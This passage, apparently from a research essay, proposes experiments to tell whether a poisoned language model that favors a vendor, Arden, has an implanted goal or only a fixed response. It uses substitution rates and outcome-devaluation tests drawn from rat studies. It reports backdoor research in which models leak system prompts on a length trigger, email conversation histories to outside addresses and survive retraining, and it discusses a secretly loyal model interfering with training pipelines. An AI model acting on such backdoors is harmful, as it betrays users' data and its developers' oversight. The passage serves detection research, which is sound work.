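One way to test for varying means is to put the model in a situation where the trained output would be irrelevant but other actions would serve the suspected end. For the payroll assistant, the tester could ask it to:

- edit a company's rules for buying software, where one optional clause would exclude Arden
- schedule sales demonstrations by four vendors, including Arden
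- decide which vendor's file format a new data-import program should support first.

Nobody in these conversations asks which payroll software to buy, so the sentence about Arden would be out of place, but each task includes a choice that could bring Arden customers. The tester has to avoid asking for an opinion about vendors, because that would reintroduce the cue from training.

A model with a fixed response should do these tasks normally, or insert the recommendation where it makes no sense. A broad association is harder to rule out, because a positive association with Arden could affect many choices. The model might add a compliment to the schedule or put Arden at the top of the list. The tester can separate the two explanations by designing tasks in which favoring Arden differs from helping it win customers. For example, the user might mention that the buying committee always forgets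 whoever presents first. A model with only a positive association might still give Arden the first slot as an honor, but a model with the goal of winning customers for Arden would put it last.

In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon proposes giving a deliberately loyal model access to a simulated pipeline for developing AI models and watching what it tries to do. Kwon reasons that a loyalty can have catastrophic effects only if later models share it, so a loyal model would have a reason to influence how developers train its successors. If the model interfered with the pipeline although none of its training examples involved one, researchers would have evidence that it had found a new way to serve the same goal. They would still need to show that a copy trained on an equally complex rule with no beneficiary did not interfere.

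### Blocking the trained output

In the other procedure, the tester keeps the original situation but prevents the usual output. A payroll conversation still supplies the trigger, but the assistant can't deliver its recommendation. The tester can prevent the output in several ways, each of which also changes something else.

| Block | In the Arden case | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
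| Remove the tool | The assistant usually recommends vendors through a tool that displays a product card, and the tester removes this tool | The tool's presence may have been part of the trigger |
| Reject the answer | A form accepts only vendors from a list that lacks Arden | The error message may read as criticism of Arden or as an order to drop it |
| Train the output away | The tester fine-tunes the assistant on neutral answers to payroll questions | The extra training may weaken a goal or an association along with the sentence |

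The tester must also leave another route open and make sure it would work. If nothing the assistant can do would win Arden a customer, a goal-directed model has no more reason to act than any other. Blocking the recommendation also differs from breaking the link between action and result, where the assistant can still recommend Arden but doing so has no effect.

When its usual route is blocked, an assistant with a fixed response should keep entering "Arden" in the form, call the missing tool, or give up and answer normally. An assistant with a broad association should praise Arden wherever it can still write freely, whether or not the buyer will read the praise. An assistant with an implanted goal should switch to whichever route still leads to a sale.

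Error messages complicate the test because developers train AI agents to work around obstacles. An agent whose entry fails may type the same thing in the comments box, as it would with any rejected entry. It has then found another means, but its goal may be only to deliver its answer, not to increase Arden's sales. The tester can separate the two goals by offering a comments box that nobody reads alongside a scoring decision that determines the purchase. An agent that only tries to deliver its answer should use the comments box.

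If the copy trained on an arbitrary rule works around blocks as often as the assistant that favors Arden, a general habit of persistence explains the behavior of both.

### The substitution rate

Counting how often the model takes another route isn't enough, because it might have taken that route anyway. A simple score that corrects for this is the substitution rate:

S = P(takes the route | it would help) − P(takes the route | it would not help).

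The tester measures both probabilities with the trained output blocked or irrelevant. A value near zero means the model takes the route about equally often whether or not it serves the suspected end. A large positive value means the route's usefulness affects whether the model takes it.

Suppose a small-business owner uses a scoring sheet to compare four payroll vendors on price, features, security and customer support. The vendor with the highest weighted total gets the contract. The sheet has no space for a recommendation, and the owner asks the assistant only to set the weights. One vendor, Arden, scores 9 out of 10 for support and lower on the other criteria. In one version of the sheet, its rivals score 6 for support, so giving support the largest weight would help Arden. In the other version, the rivals also score 9, so a heavy weight on support gives no vendor an advantage. Arden's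 row is identical in both versions, so the wording about Arden doesn't change.

The following numbers are hypothetical, with 200 conversations behind each percentage. The "route" is giving customer support the largest weight.

| Hypothetical assistant | Takes the route when it would help Arden | Takes the route when it would not help | Substitution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tune | 21% | 20% | 1 point |
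| Fixed response | 22% | 21% | 1 point |
| Broad association | 46% | 43% | 3 points |
| Implanted goal | 58% | 20% | 38 points |
| Clean fine-tune, openly told to win customers for Arden | 74% | 19% | 55 points |

On the first version of the sheet, the assistant with the broad association takes the route 46% of the time, compared with 21% for the clean fine-tune. This could happen if the poisoned examples praised Arden's customer support, so that Arden's name makes the assistant treat support as important. A tester who ran only this version might have reported a goal. The second version shows that the assistant's preference for support hardly depends on whether it helps Arden.

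Each percentage is based on 200 conversations, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points for the implanted goal and 10 for the broad association. The broad association's true rate could be as high as 13 points, so the tester shouldn't describe it as zero.

Another check is to give Arden's scores to a rival. An assistant might put extra weight on support because the vendors differ on it, which is a reasonable way to design a scoring sheet. It would then favor whichever vendor had the best support. This explanation fails if the substitution rate is 38 points for Arden but 1 point for the rival with the same scores.

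The tester should calculate the rate separately for each route, because an average can hide the headless frog's second reflex. Suppose one assistant has substitution rates of 38 points on the scoring sheet, 35 on the demonstrations and 29 on the import program, while another has rates of 95, 0 and 0. Their averages are close, at 34 and 32 points, but the first pattern fits a goal, while the second looks like a response that the attacker planted specifically for scoring sheets. A tester who can read the poisoned data may find scoring sheets in it that settle the question.

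Sampled choices can also miss a weak tendency. Kwon suggests looking at the probabilities a model assigns to actions it doesn't take. A tester with access to these probabilities could check whether the helpful weighting becomes more likely when it would benefit Arden, even if the assistant rarely chooses it. This would reveal smaller effects from the same number of conversations, though the tester would still need both versions of the sheet to interpret them.

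### Survival after retraining

Training the output away makes the results especially easy to misread, because a behavior that survives retraining can look like pursuit of a goal. A behavior survives if further training fails to remove it, which depends on how training changes the model's weights. A model pursues an end under blockage if it takes another route while the usual one is closed, and this depends on how it chooses among its available actions.

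*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026) describes a backdoor that persists without any sign that the model is pursuing a goal. Its trigger is the length of the input, so no particular word or topic sets it off. In one version, the model reveals its system prompt once the input reaches about 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

The researchers tested this model with system prompts absent from its training data. It leaked the exact prompt in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, which is slightly below the intended threshold, and in 100% at 67 tokens. It also copied system prompts made of random characters with high accuracy, so it can't have been recalling common prompts from training.

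Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the leaking model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The leak still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning, so an ordinary performance check would not have exposed the problem.

The leak partly survives retraining and adapts to every new system prompt, but neither result shows that it is purposeful. A simple rule of copying the system prompt into the reply when the input is long enough explains both results. Partial survival is also unsurprising because the news articles used for retraining gave the model no examples that trained it to stop leaking.

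Another experiment in the paper used a length trigger that made the model assign long news articles to one particular topic. Wen and colleagues gave the model short articles of 30–60 tokens and changed only the numbers that mark each token's position in the sequence. With normal spacing between these numbers, the model chose the attacker's topic 24.2% of the time, which matches how common that topic was. Doubling the spacing raised the figure to 81.7%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. The model's answers changed even though the text and the consequences of the answer stayed the same, as would be expected from a conditioned response. However, the researchers did not run this test on the model that leaked its system prompt.

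A third version of the backdoor could be used to test whether the model pursues a goal. In long conversations, the model tries to email the conversation history to an outside address, and it did this correctly in 75% of conversations with at least 700 tokens. In a simulation, a tester could remove the email tool and leave other tools, only some of which can reach the same recipient. If the model switched mainly to those that can, that would suggest it is trying to get the history to the recipient. Finding that the model still calls the email tool after retraining would show only that retraining had not removed the behavior.

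Other backdoors vary widely in how well they survive further fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews BadAgent, an earlier set of attacks on agents that browse the web, shop online and operate computers. Those attacks generally still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. By contrast, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning could erase a different installed behavior while preserving the model's abilities. These results don't show whether either behavior came from a goal, because a fixed response can be durable and an implanted goal could be fragile. For example, a model that helps Arden by five different routes could lose the whole disposition after a few hundred new examples.

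Retraining can also hide a behavior without removing it. Lamerton and Roger cite experiments by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through safety training, and training against the bad behavior could conceal it. A tester who trains away the Arden recommendation should therefore repeat the baseline measurements, with new wording and new kinds of users, before looking for substitutes. Otherwise, the old response might reappear under slightly different conditions, and the tester might mistake it for a new means.

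The clearest design measures the other routes to the same end before and after retraining. Suppose direct recommendations of Arden fall from 70% to 2%, while the substitution rate on the scoring sheet only falls from 38 to 36 points. Retraining would then have removed one output but left the tendency to help Arden in place, as we would expect if the model had an implanted goal. If both had fallen sharply, the tester couldn't tell whether a goal had disappeared or the model had only ever learned a set of related responses.

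### When the model cannot find a route

A substitution rate of zero may mean only that the model couldn't work out what would help, perhaps because it got the scoring sheet's arithmetic wrong.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a way to separate ability from the use of ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal." They then compare the model's actual result with the result it could have reached by using its abilities fully. In simplified notation:

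GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_able is the result predicted if the model fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

The tasks take place in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each 5–10 cm high. The model gives commands such as measuring a block or stacking one on another, and the program replies with the new state of the world. There were four main tasks:

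- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The measurements are noisy, and the model knows that repeating them improves the estimate.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the exact heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** work out the two equal towers and also build them. Each command has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia sometimes interrupts the task.
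- **Combined task:** build the two equal towers without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate R_able, Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills in separate runs. For the tallest-tower task, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of that size to the true heights, picked the two blocks that appeared tallest, and recorded the true height of the resulting tower. Repeating this 10,000 times gave the height the model should reach if it measured as carefully in the full task as in the separate runs.

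For example, with five blocks, a random pair has an average height of 15 cm, and the two tallest have an average of 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring errors would reduce its best average to 17.2 cm, but its towers actually average 16.4 cm, its score is (16.4 − 15) / (17.2 − 15), or about 0.64. The model lost 0.3 cm through limited ability and 0.8 cm by not using the ability it had.

None of the real models was clearly fully goal-directed on the information-gathering and combined tasks, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building specified towers but did no better than the other models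 when they also had to plan them.

The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests the score measures a fairly stable property. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

Everitt and colleagues also ran a test similar to blocking an output. They asked the model to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed when it reached a certain height. The model could then give up or start again. Apart from the Gemini models, models that rebuilt more tended to score higher on goal-directedness. But rebuilding the tower uses the same means again, and iron filings drawn to a magnet are persistent too. The researchers raise a similar concern about counting repeated measurements, since a language model can get stuck repeating its previous output. An assistant that enters "Arden" in a form twenty times may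 be stuck in the same way.

The researchers queried these models in March and April 2025, so the results don't show how well current models use their abilities. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the program's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent in a grid world always fetched a key when a locked door blocked its path, though useless keys attracted it too.

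These experiments also differ from tests for poisoning because Everitt and colleagues put the goal in the prompt and explicitly exclude goals that a model acquired in training. Models may use their abilities even less for an implanted goal than for one in the prompt.

The tester can adapt the same method to the scoring sheet by checking, in separate conversations, whether the assistant can identify the vendor with the best support, work out which weight would raise that vendor's total, and fill in the sheet correctly. Suppose it succeeds at these steps 95%, 90% and 98% of the time. If the successes are independent, it should complete all three steps about 84% of the time. The hypothetical assistant with an open instruction did so 74% of the time, so some of the shortfall comes from not combining skills it has.

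The tester can then express the poisoned assistant's substitution rate as a share of what the instructed assistant achieves, using the clean fine-tune as the baseline:

(38 − 1) / (55 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

The poisoned assistant shows about 69% of the substitution that an open instruction produces. This ratio is more informative than the raw 38 points, which would be only 40% of the instructed assistant's result if that assistant had reached 95. If both assistants are near zero, the ratio is meaningless and the tester needs to make the route easier, for example by explaining in both versions of the sheet how each weight would change the ranking. That tells the assistant how to help Arden without giving it a reason to.

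*How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that narrow training can degrade a model's general capabilities, so poisoning can damage the abilities this test relies on. An instructed copy of the original assistant might be better at finding routes than the poisoned one, which would make the comparison unfair. To check this, the tester can openly tell the poisoned assistant to win customers for a rival of Arden. If it finds the scoring-sheet route for the rival but doesn't use it for Arden without an instruction, lack of ability is a poor explanation for the difference. The assistant may still have failed to notice the route in Arden's case, because no instruction prompted it to look for one.

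### What researchers have tried on poisoned models

A limited search found no published study that ran either procedure on a poisoned model. The closest study is *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), which tested an agent with a hidden harmful action under 45 combinations of technical faults. The agent never repeated the action, but this isn't evidence against an implanted goal, because Haryati and Zychlinski had trained it to act only once.

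The narrow loyalty models are better candidates, but the published scores can't show whether they find other means to the same end. Lamerton and Roger's activation rate counts only encouragement of extreme action, so it would miss a model that quietly slanted a biography or a voter guide in A's favor.

Substitution would probably be rare, since the researchers think fine-tuning produced an especially narrow behavior. They also measured how much fine-tuning had changed the models on ordinary chats, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next word and grows as those probabilities differ. It stayed below 0.006 nats for the three main models and the one trained only on positive examples, so these models behaved almost exactly like the originals in those chats.

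Part of this closeness comes from the training method. Lamerton and Roger penalized the models for departing from the original's probabilities on ordinary chats, which helps to hide the loyalty. The penalty would also have discouraged the models from finding new ways to help A in those chats, so training may have suppressed the behavior that a test for varying means is designed to detect. The average could also hide rare exceptions, because most ordinary chats offer no opportunity to help a politician, and one slanted answer among thousands would barely change it.

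A first experiment could use these same models. The tester would ask each one to shorten a voter guide by deleting one of two facts about A, one flattering and one unflattering. One version of the prompt would say that voters will read the guide, and the other would say that nobody will. The substitution rate would be how much more often the model deletes the unflattering fact in the first version than in the second. The untrained models and a different politician would serve as controls. Testing a copy trained without the penalty would show whether the penalty, which was meant to hide the loyalty, also kept it narrow.

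## Testing whether the behavior changes when its result loses value

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants food or because the sight of the lever triggers a habit. Psychologists distinguish the two with a test called outcome devaluation. They make the food worthless to the rat, leave the lever unchanged, and check whether the rat still presses it. A tester can do the same with the payroll assistant by leaving it free to recommend Arden and changing only the value of a new customer.

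### The experiment with the spoiled food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food. The rats also received a second type whether or not they pressed the lever. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session.

The experimenters then gave each rat an aversion to one of the two foods. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the usual method. The rat eats the food and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several pairings, it eats less of that food. In the 1981 experiments, one group acquired an aversion to the food it had earned by pressing, and the control group acquired an aversion to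 the free food. The groups therefore differed only in whether pressing had produced the food they disliked.

The rats then went back to the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing no longer delivered anything. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. Pressing had never brought them food they disliked, so they couldn't have learned from experience to press less. They had to combine their knowledge that pressing produces this food with their separately learned aversion to it.

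Afterwards, Adams and Dickinson ran reacquisition tests to confirm that the two aversions were about equally strong. If the control rats' aversion had been weaker, that alone might have explained why they pressed more.

Withholding the food makes the result interpretable. If the lever had delivered the spoiled food, a rat pressing purely from habit could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. *Stimulus control of habits* reports this kind of learning in rats with an aversion to their sucrose pellets. They pressed as much as untreated rats in the extinction test, but pressed less once pressing produced pellets again. A researcher who ran only the second test would have called them goal-directed. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards* explains that when a test gives no feedback, only expectations about each outcome's current worth can guide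 the choice.

When a result loses value, animals don't always reduce every action that leads to it. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for a sugar solution. Making the rats ill right after they drank it reduced the second action but left the first unchanged. In a follow-up experiment, rats that tasted the solution again after the illness also performed the first action less. Rescorla, using a different apparatus, found that re-tasting wasn't necessary. A tester of the payroll assistant should therefore score both the final recommendation and earlier steps, such as offering to compare vendors, because the earlier steps might not change even if the model has a goal.

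### Changing what the action produces

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, give two conditions for devaluation to change an action directly. The animal must know that the action produces the outcome, and it must be able to judge the outcome by its current needs and use that judgment in deciding whether to act. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives almost the same criteria. They correspond to p and v in the working definition, the probability of a result given an output and the worth of that result. Devaluation changes v, so testing p takes a different experiment.

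One such experiment is contingency degradation, in which the reward starts to arrive whether or not the animal acts. Researchers measure the strength of the link as

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action).

*Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour* describes a task in which people press the space bar to fill a vase with flowers, and a press wins 20 pence 60% of the time. Later, rewards also arrive without a press, first with a probability of 30% and then 60%. This lowers ΔP, the probability of a reward with a press minus the probability without one, from 0.6 to 0.3 and then to zero. At zero, the money is worth as much as before, but pressing brings no more of it than waiting does.

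An omission test makes ΔP negative. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a reward arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the timer. Mice with limited training pressed less, but overtrained mice kept pressing at high rates during the hour-long test and so earned fewer rewards.

The omission result is ambiguous because the mice can learn during the test. A mouse might press less because the habit weakens when food stops following it. A mouse that keeps pressing might want the food but be slow to work out the new rule. The researchers also ran a ten-minute test without rewards the next day, which prevents further learning from rewards but doesn't undo what the mice learned in the first hour.

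Weakening the link between pressing and reward without breaking it creates another problem. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* points out that when pressing has no downside, it remains the best strategy as long as ΔP is above zero. Someone who keeps pressing after ΔP falls from 0.6 to 0.3 may still be maximizing rewards.

Testers still need both kinds of experiment, because an animal could pass the devaluation test without working out the consequences of its actions each time. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses a mechanism that stores which situations usually follow each action and combines these predictions with the current value of each situation. An animal using this mechanism would react to spoiled food immediately, but its predictions would be out of date if the lever began to produce something else. The early devaluation studies changed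 only the rewards, so they can't rule this mechanism out. An assistant that had stored "recommendations bring Arden customers" would stop recommending Arden when customers became a burden, but it might still recommend Arden to someone locked into another vendor's contract.

### Why persistence is hard to interpret

If an animal keeps pressing a lever after the reward has been devalued, researchers usually call the behavior a habit. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, object that this infers a habit from a failure to find goal-directed control. The animal might be confused, might never have learned what the lever does, or might be trying out its options, or the study might have been too small to detect a difference. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, likewise say that interpreting insensitivity to devaluation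 as habit is controversial because habit lacks a positive definition.

Persistent behavior can serve a goal that the researcher overlooked. Watson and colleagues discuss De Houwer's argument about regular moviegoers, who are more likely than others to eat stale popcorn in a cinema. They may eat it out of habit, or because they think a film isn't complete without popcorn, even if it's stale.

Some experiments provide more direct evidence of a habit. In one that Watson and colleagues describe, Hardwick and others taught people which of four keys to press for each of four cues, then swapped two of the keys. People who had practiced for 4,000 trials over four days tended to press the old key if they had only 300–600 milliseconds to prepare. With more time, they pressed the right one. A similar test of the payroll assistant would compare its immediate answers with those it gives after writing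 out its reasoning. If bad news about Arden removed the recommendation only from the reasoned answers, this would suggest that the payroll cue still prompts the recommendation and that reasoning overrides it. The tester would still have to find out whether the reasoning was meant to benefit Arden or the user.

A habit and a goal can also influence the same action. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, course notes by Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, attributes the results of one of Dickinson's experiments to this combination, because the rats pressed less after devaluation but didn't stop. Averages can also hide differences between individuals. In a study of people by Pool and colleagues, summarized by Watson and colleagues, about a third responded less for the devalued food and two-thirds made no real distinction, yet the group as a whole looked goal-directed. If an assistant's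 recommendations fall from 70% to 35%, the tester should therefore check whether they became less likely on every prompt or disappeared on half of the prompts and stayed the same on the rest.

Habits can also turn back into goal-directed actions. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats pressed a lever so often that devaluing the food it delivered no longer reduced their pressing. When the researchers gave some of these rats an unexpected meal of a different food just before the test, devaluation reduced their pressing again. Moving rats to a different box had a similar effect. Bouton concludes that habit learning suppresses the earlier knowledge of what the lever produces but doesn't erase it.

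The news in a devaluation test also changes the context unexpectedly, so an assistant that thinks about Arden's profits after reading about them may not do so in an ordinary payroll conversation. The comparison with rats is limited because the rats' habits began as actions that earned food. A model that learned from written examples was never rewarded with a customer for recommending Arden, so it may have no earlier goal to recover.

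The number of poisoned examples an attacker used is also a poor guide to whether the model acquired a goal or a fixed response, because the amount of training does not reliably predict which one forms. Bouton describes rats that stayed goal-directed after about 1,054 pairings of pressing and food, although other procedures produce habits in about 360. The goal-directed rats received food during only half of the tones that signaled it might be available, and Bouton thinks this uncertainty kept them attending to their actions. In people, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce stronger habits through longer training and failed each time. The simulated agent in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) adapted more slowly to a degraded contingency after longer training, but that agent has a built-in penalty for departing from its default behavior.

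### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) generalizes the idea behind these tests by defining an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

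0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the cheese moves, so that it is on the right with a probability of only 0.1, these figures swap and the mouse should go left. They also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. The first change affects which square is worth reaching, like devaluation, and the second affects where each choice leads, like a contingency change. In both cases the mouse has to be aware of the change before it chooses.

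The same approach can show what an agent wants for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, then it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. This helps with the earlier problem of a model that wants to sign up Arden customers even at a loss, whose behavior could look like a fixed response in a devaluation test. The tester could tell the model that Arden has sold all its present and future payroll income for a fixed sum, and then vary whether a recommendation would win a customer. If the model still adjusts its recommendations, it cares about sign-ups themselves, and if it stops adjusting them, it probably wanted the income.

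Kenton and colleagues don't count most trained reinforcement-learning policies as agents, since a policy that stops learning can't adapt to a change in what its actions do. Similarly, a thermostat carries on as before if someone swaps its heater for a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. A fixed response to payroll questions is comparable. The attacker would have written different examples if Arden sold something else, so the attacker and the model together pursue Arden's interests, while the model alone just produces the recommendation. Unlike a thermostat, however, a language model with fixed weights can still respond to a description of new consequences, and the tester has to measure that response.

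*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the method for relying on a distinction between ordinary variables and "mechanisms," which determine how the ordinary variables affect one another. Kenton and colleagues don't specify what makes something a mechanism, and their algorithm can find an agent in one diagram of a system and none in an equivalent diagram. The critique adds that the algorithm is a theoretical tool that researchers can't apply in practice. The first objection matters especially for language models. A report that Arden loses money on new customers describes a change in how sales affect Arden, but it is also more input text. The definition doesn't determine which of the two the model is responding to, so the tester needs controls.

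### Making new customers a burden to Arden

The tester can devalue the result by adding a credible business report to a payroll conversation. The report says that Arden loses about $400 a year on each new payroll customer. A loss works better than zero profit, because zero profit would give the model no reason to recommend Arden but also no reason to avoid it.

The control can be modeled on Adams and Dickinson's free food, which was also unpleasant but hadn't been produced by pressing the lever. For Arden, the equivalent could be an office building the company owns that loses money whatever the assistant recommends. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, each rat served as its own control, with one food followed by lithium chloride and the other by harmless salt water. The tester can likewise give the same assistant both kinds of news in separate conversations.

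This produces a two-by-two design. The report is about either new customers or the building, and says that Arden either earns or loses money on it. The four versions should match in length, in how often they mention Arden, and in the size of the total gain or loss. Each also says that the user's price and service are guaranteed, so an honest adviser has no reason to worry that Arden's finances will affect the user.

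The drop specific to the devalued result is

D = (R₁ − R₂) − (R₃ − R₄),

where R₁ and R₂ are the recommendation rates when new customers earn and lose Arden money, and R₃ and R₄ are the rates when the building does. The following rates are hypothetical, with 200 conversations behind each one.

| Hypothetical assistant | Customers earn money | Customers lose money | Building earns money | Building loses money | Specific drop |
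|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | 70% | 69% | 71% | 70% | 0 points |
| Broad association | 72% | 55% | 71% | 56% | 2 points |
| Implanted goal | 71% | 22% | 70% | 61% | 40 points |
| Clean fine-tune, in conversations where Arden suits the user best | 71% | 60% | 70% | 61% | 2 points |
| Untrained assistant, openly told to increase Arden's profits | 88% | 12% | 87% | 84% | 73 points |

The broad association's recommendations fall by 17 points when customers lose money, but they also fall by 15 points after bad news about the building, so the 17-point drop alone doesn't indicate a goal. The clean fine-tune normally recommends Arden too rarely for its rate to fall much, so the tester uses conversations in which Arden is the best choice. The clean fine-tune's specific drop is still small, so ordinary caution about a struggling company can't explain the 40 points.

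The specific drop has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points in the first four rows and 9 points in the last, so a modest goal could still produce the result of zero seen for the fixed response. To rule out a specific drop of more than 10 points, the tester needs about 320 conversations in each of the four cells, even if the estimate is exactly zero. Setting that limit beforehand partly answers the objection that the evidence for a habit is only a null result.

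The size of the drop also depends on how often the assistant recommended Arden to begin with. An assistant that recommends Arden 20% of the time can't fall by 40 percentage points, and Watson and colleagues advise researchers to adjust difference scores for the overall level of responding. In the hypothetical implanted-goal case, the rate falls by 69% of its starting value when customers lose money and by 13% when the building loses money.

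### Obedience, disbelief and tone

An assistant may drop the recommendation because it takes "Arden loses money on every new customer" as a polite request to stop sending customers. To check, the tester can write a version in which an Arden manager would prefer fewer recommendations because the sales team is busy, although each new customer still earns the company $400. An obedient assistant should stop, while one that wants to increase Arden's profits has a reason to continue.

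A stronger test makes a new behavior valuable without asking for it. Suppose the report says that Arden now loses money on its own customers and earns a fee whenever a firm signs with its rival, Brill, but includes no instruction to recommend Brill. If the assistant starts recommending Brill and the clean fine-tune doesn't, neither obedience nor a negative reaction to bad news explains the change well.

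The opposite error occurs when the assistant has a goal but doesn't accept that the result has lost its value. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that some people whom researchers had classed as insensitive to devaluation still found the food appealing and were pursuing it. It also discusses smokers who kept responding to cues for cigarettes after smoking their fill, because they knew they would want more later. An assistant could reason about Arden in the same way, since young companies often accept losses on new customers to gain market share. Testers therefore have to state in the report that the losses are permanent and that a larger customer base brings no other benefit.

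The model may not treat even a clear report as true. In one experiment, de Wit and colleagues trained students to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist. They then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students it would receive no more shocks, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that wrist. Afterwards, each student rated from 0 to 100 how confident they had been that the shock was gone.

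The tester can ask the payroll assistant whether another customer would help or hurt Arden, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't prompt it to think about consequences during the test. A correct answer shows that the assistant understood the report but doesn't show that it believed it. The tester can also check the openly instructed assistant's behavior. If that assistant keeps recommending Arden too, the report was probably unconvincing or unclear.

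The news about the office building already controls for gloomy language, but reports whose tone conflicts with the value of a new customer would separate the explanations further. One report could describe layoffs and a humiliating year at Arden but mention that each new customer is now worth twice as much. Another could describe a wonderful year in which the company grew so fast that it now loses money on every customer it adds. The model should recommend Arden more often after the cheerful report if a broad association makes it follow the mood of the text, and more often after the gloomy one if it has a goal of increasing Arden's profits.

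### Cutting the link between recommendation and sale

In a contingency change, customers remain valuable but the recommendation can't win one. The tester can say in the test prompt that the company's software deletes each reply *before* the business owner reads it, and in the control prompt that the software deletes it *after* the owner reads it. The prompts differ by only one word, so tone is unlikely to explain any difference in the model's behavior.

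However, deletion is a fairly weak test. Recommending Arden is pointless if nobody reads the reply, but it has no downside for the assistant, so a model with a goal might do it anyway. The tester also has to tell the model that no reply ever gets through. If even one in a hundred did, recommending Arden would still be the best strategy, just as the volunteers keep pressing a key while ΔP is above zero.

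An omission test gives the model a reason to stop naming Arden. Suppose a buying committee distrusts AI and removes from its shortlist any vendor that the assistant names. In the control version, the committee adds the named vendor to the shortlist. An assistant with a fixed response would name Arden in both versions. An assistant that wants Arden to win customers should name Arden in the control version and Arden's strongest rival in the removal version. An honest assistant might name the vendor that suits the firm least in the removal version, so the tester should make Arden's strongest rival a good match for the firm and run the clean fine-tune on the same prompts.

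The assistant is also easier to test than the mice in one way, because the tester can explain the rule in the prompt and score only the first reply, before the assistant can learn from results. Later replies are less informative. If the user writes back that the committee has just removed Arden, the assistant may change its answer because of that feedback, just as a rat acting from habit may stop pressing once the lever delivers spoiled food.

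### Related work on language models

A limited search found no published study that devalued a result or changed a contingency in this way for a language model, poisoned or not. Everitt and colleagues mention the psychological distinction between habits and goal-directed actions, but their experiments measure how fully a model uses its abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* varies the layout of a grid world while keeping its difficulty the same, and adds environments with several goals. These experiments test whether an agent still pursues its goal under new conditions, not whether it stops when the goal loses its value.

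*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) varies whether a model's answers control its rewards during training. It uses the yoked design from animal research, in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one controls them. Here the pair are identical copies of one language model, and only one copy's answers determine the rewards for both. The study then tests whether that earlier control changes how fast a copy learns from further training. It doesn't test whether either copy's behavior depends on expected results, though a yoked pair might help calibrate such a test. A tester could reward one copy when its recommendations win simulated customers for Arden and give the other copy the same rewards regardless of what it recommends. A useful test should find more sensitivity to consequences in the first copy, if the training gave it any.

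The closest existing evidence may come from Lamerton and Roger's positives-only model, which encouraged extreme action against politician A about half as often as extreme action in A's favor. That resembles a partial response to devaluation, but the users who wanted to act against A also sounded hostile to A, so the model may have been reacting to their language. A devaluation test would keep the user a devoted supporter of A in every conversation and vary only whether the action is reported to help A or ruin A's career.

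## Testing for one aim across unrelated contexts

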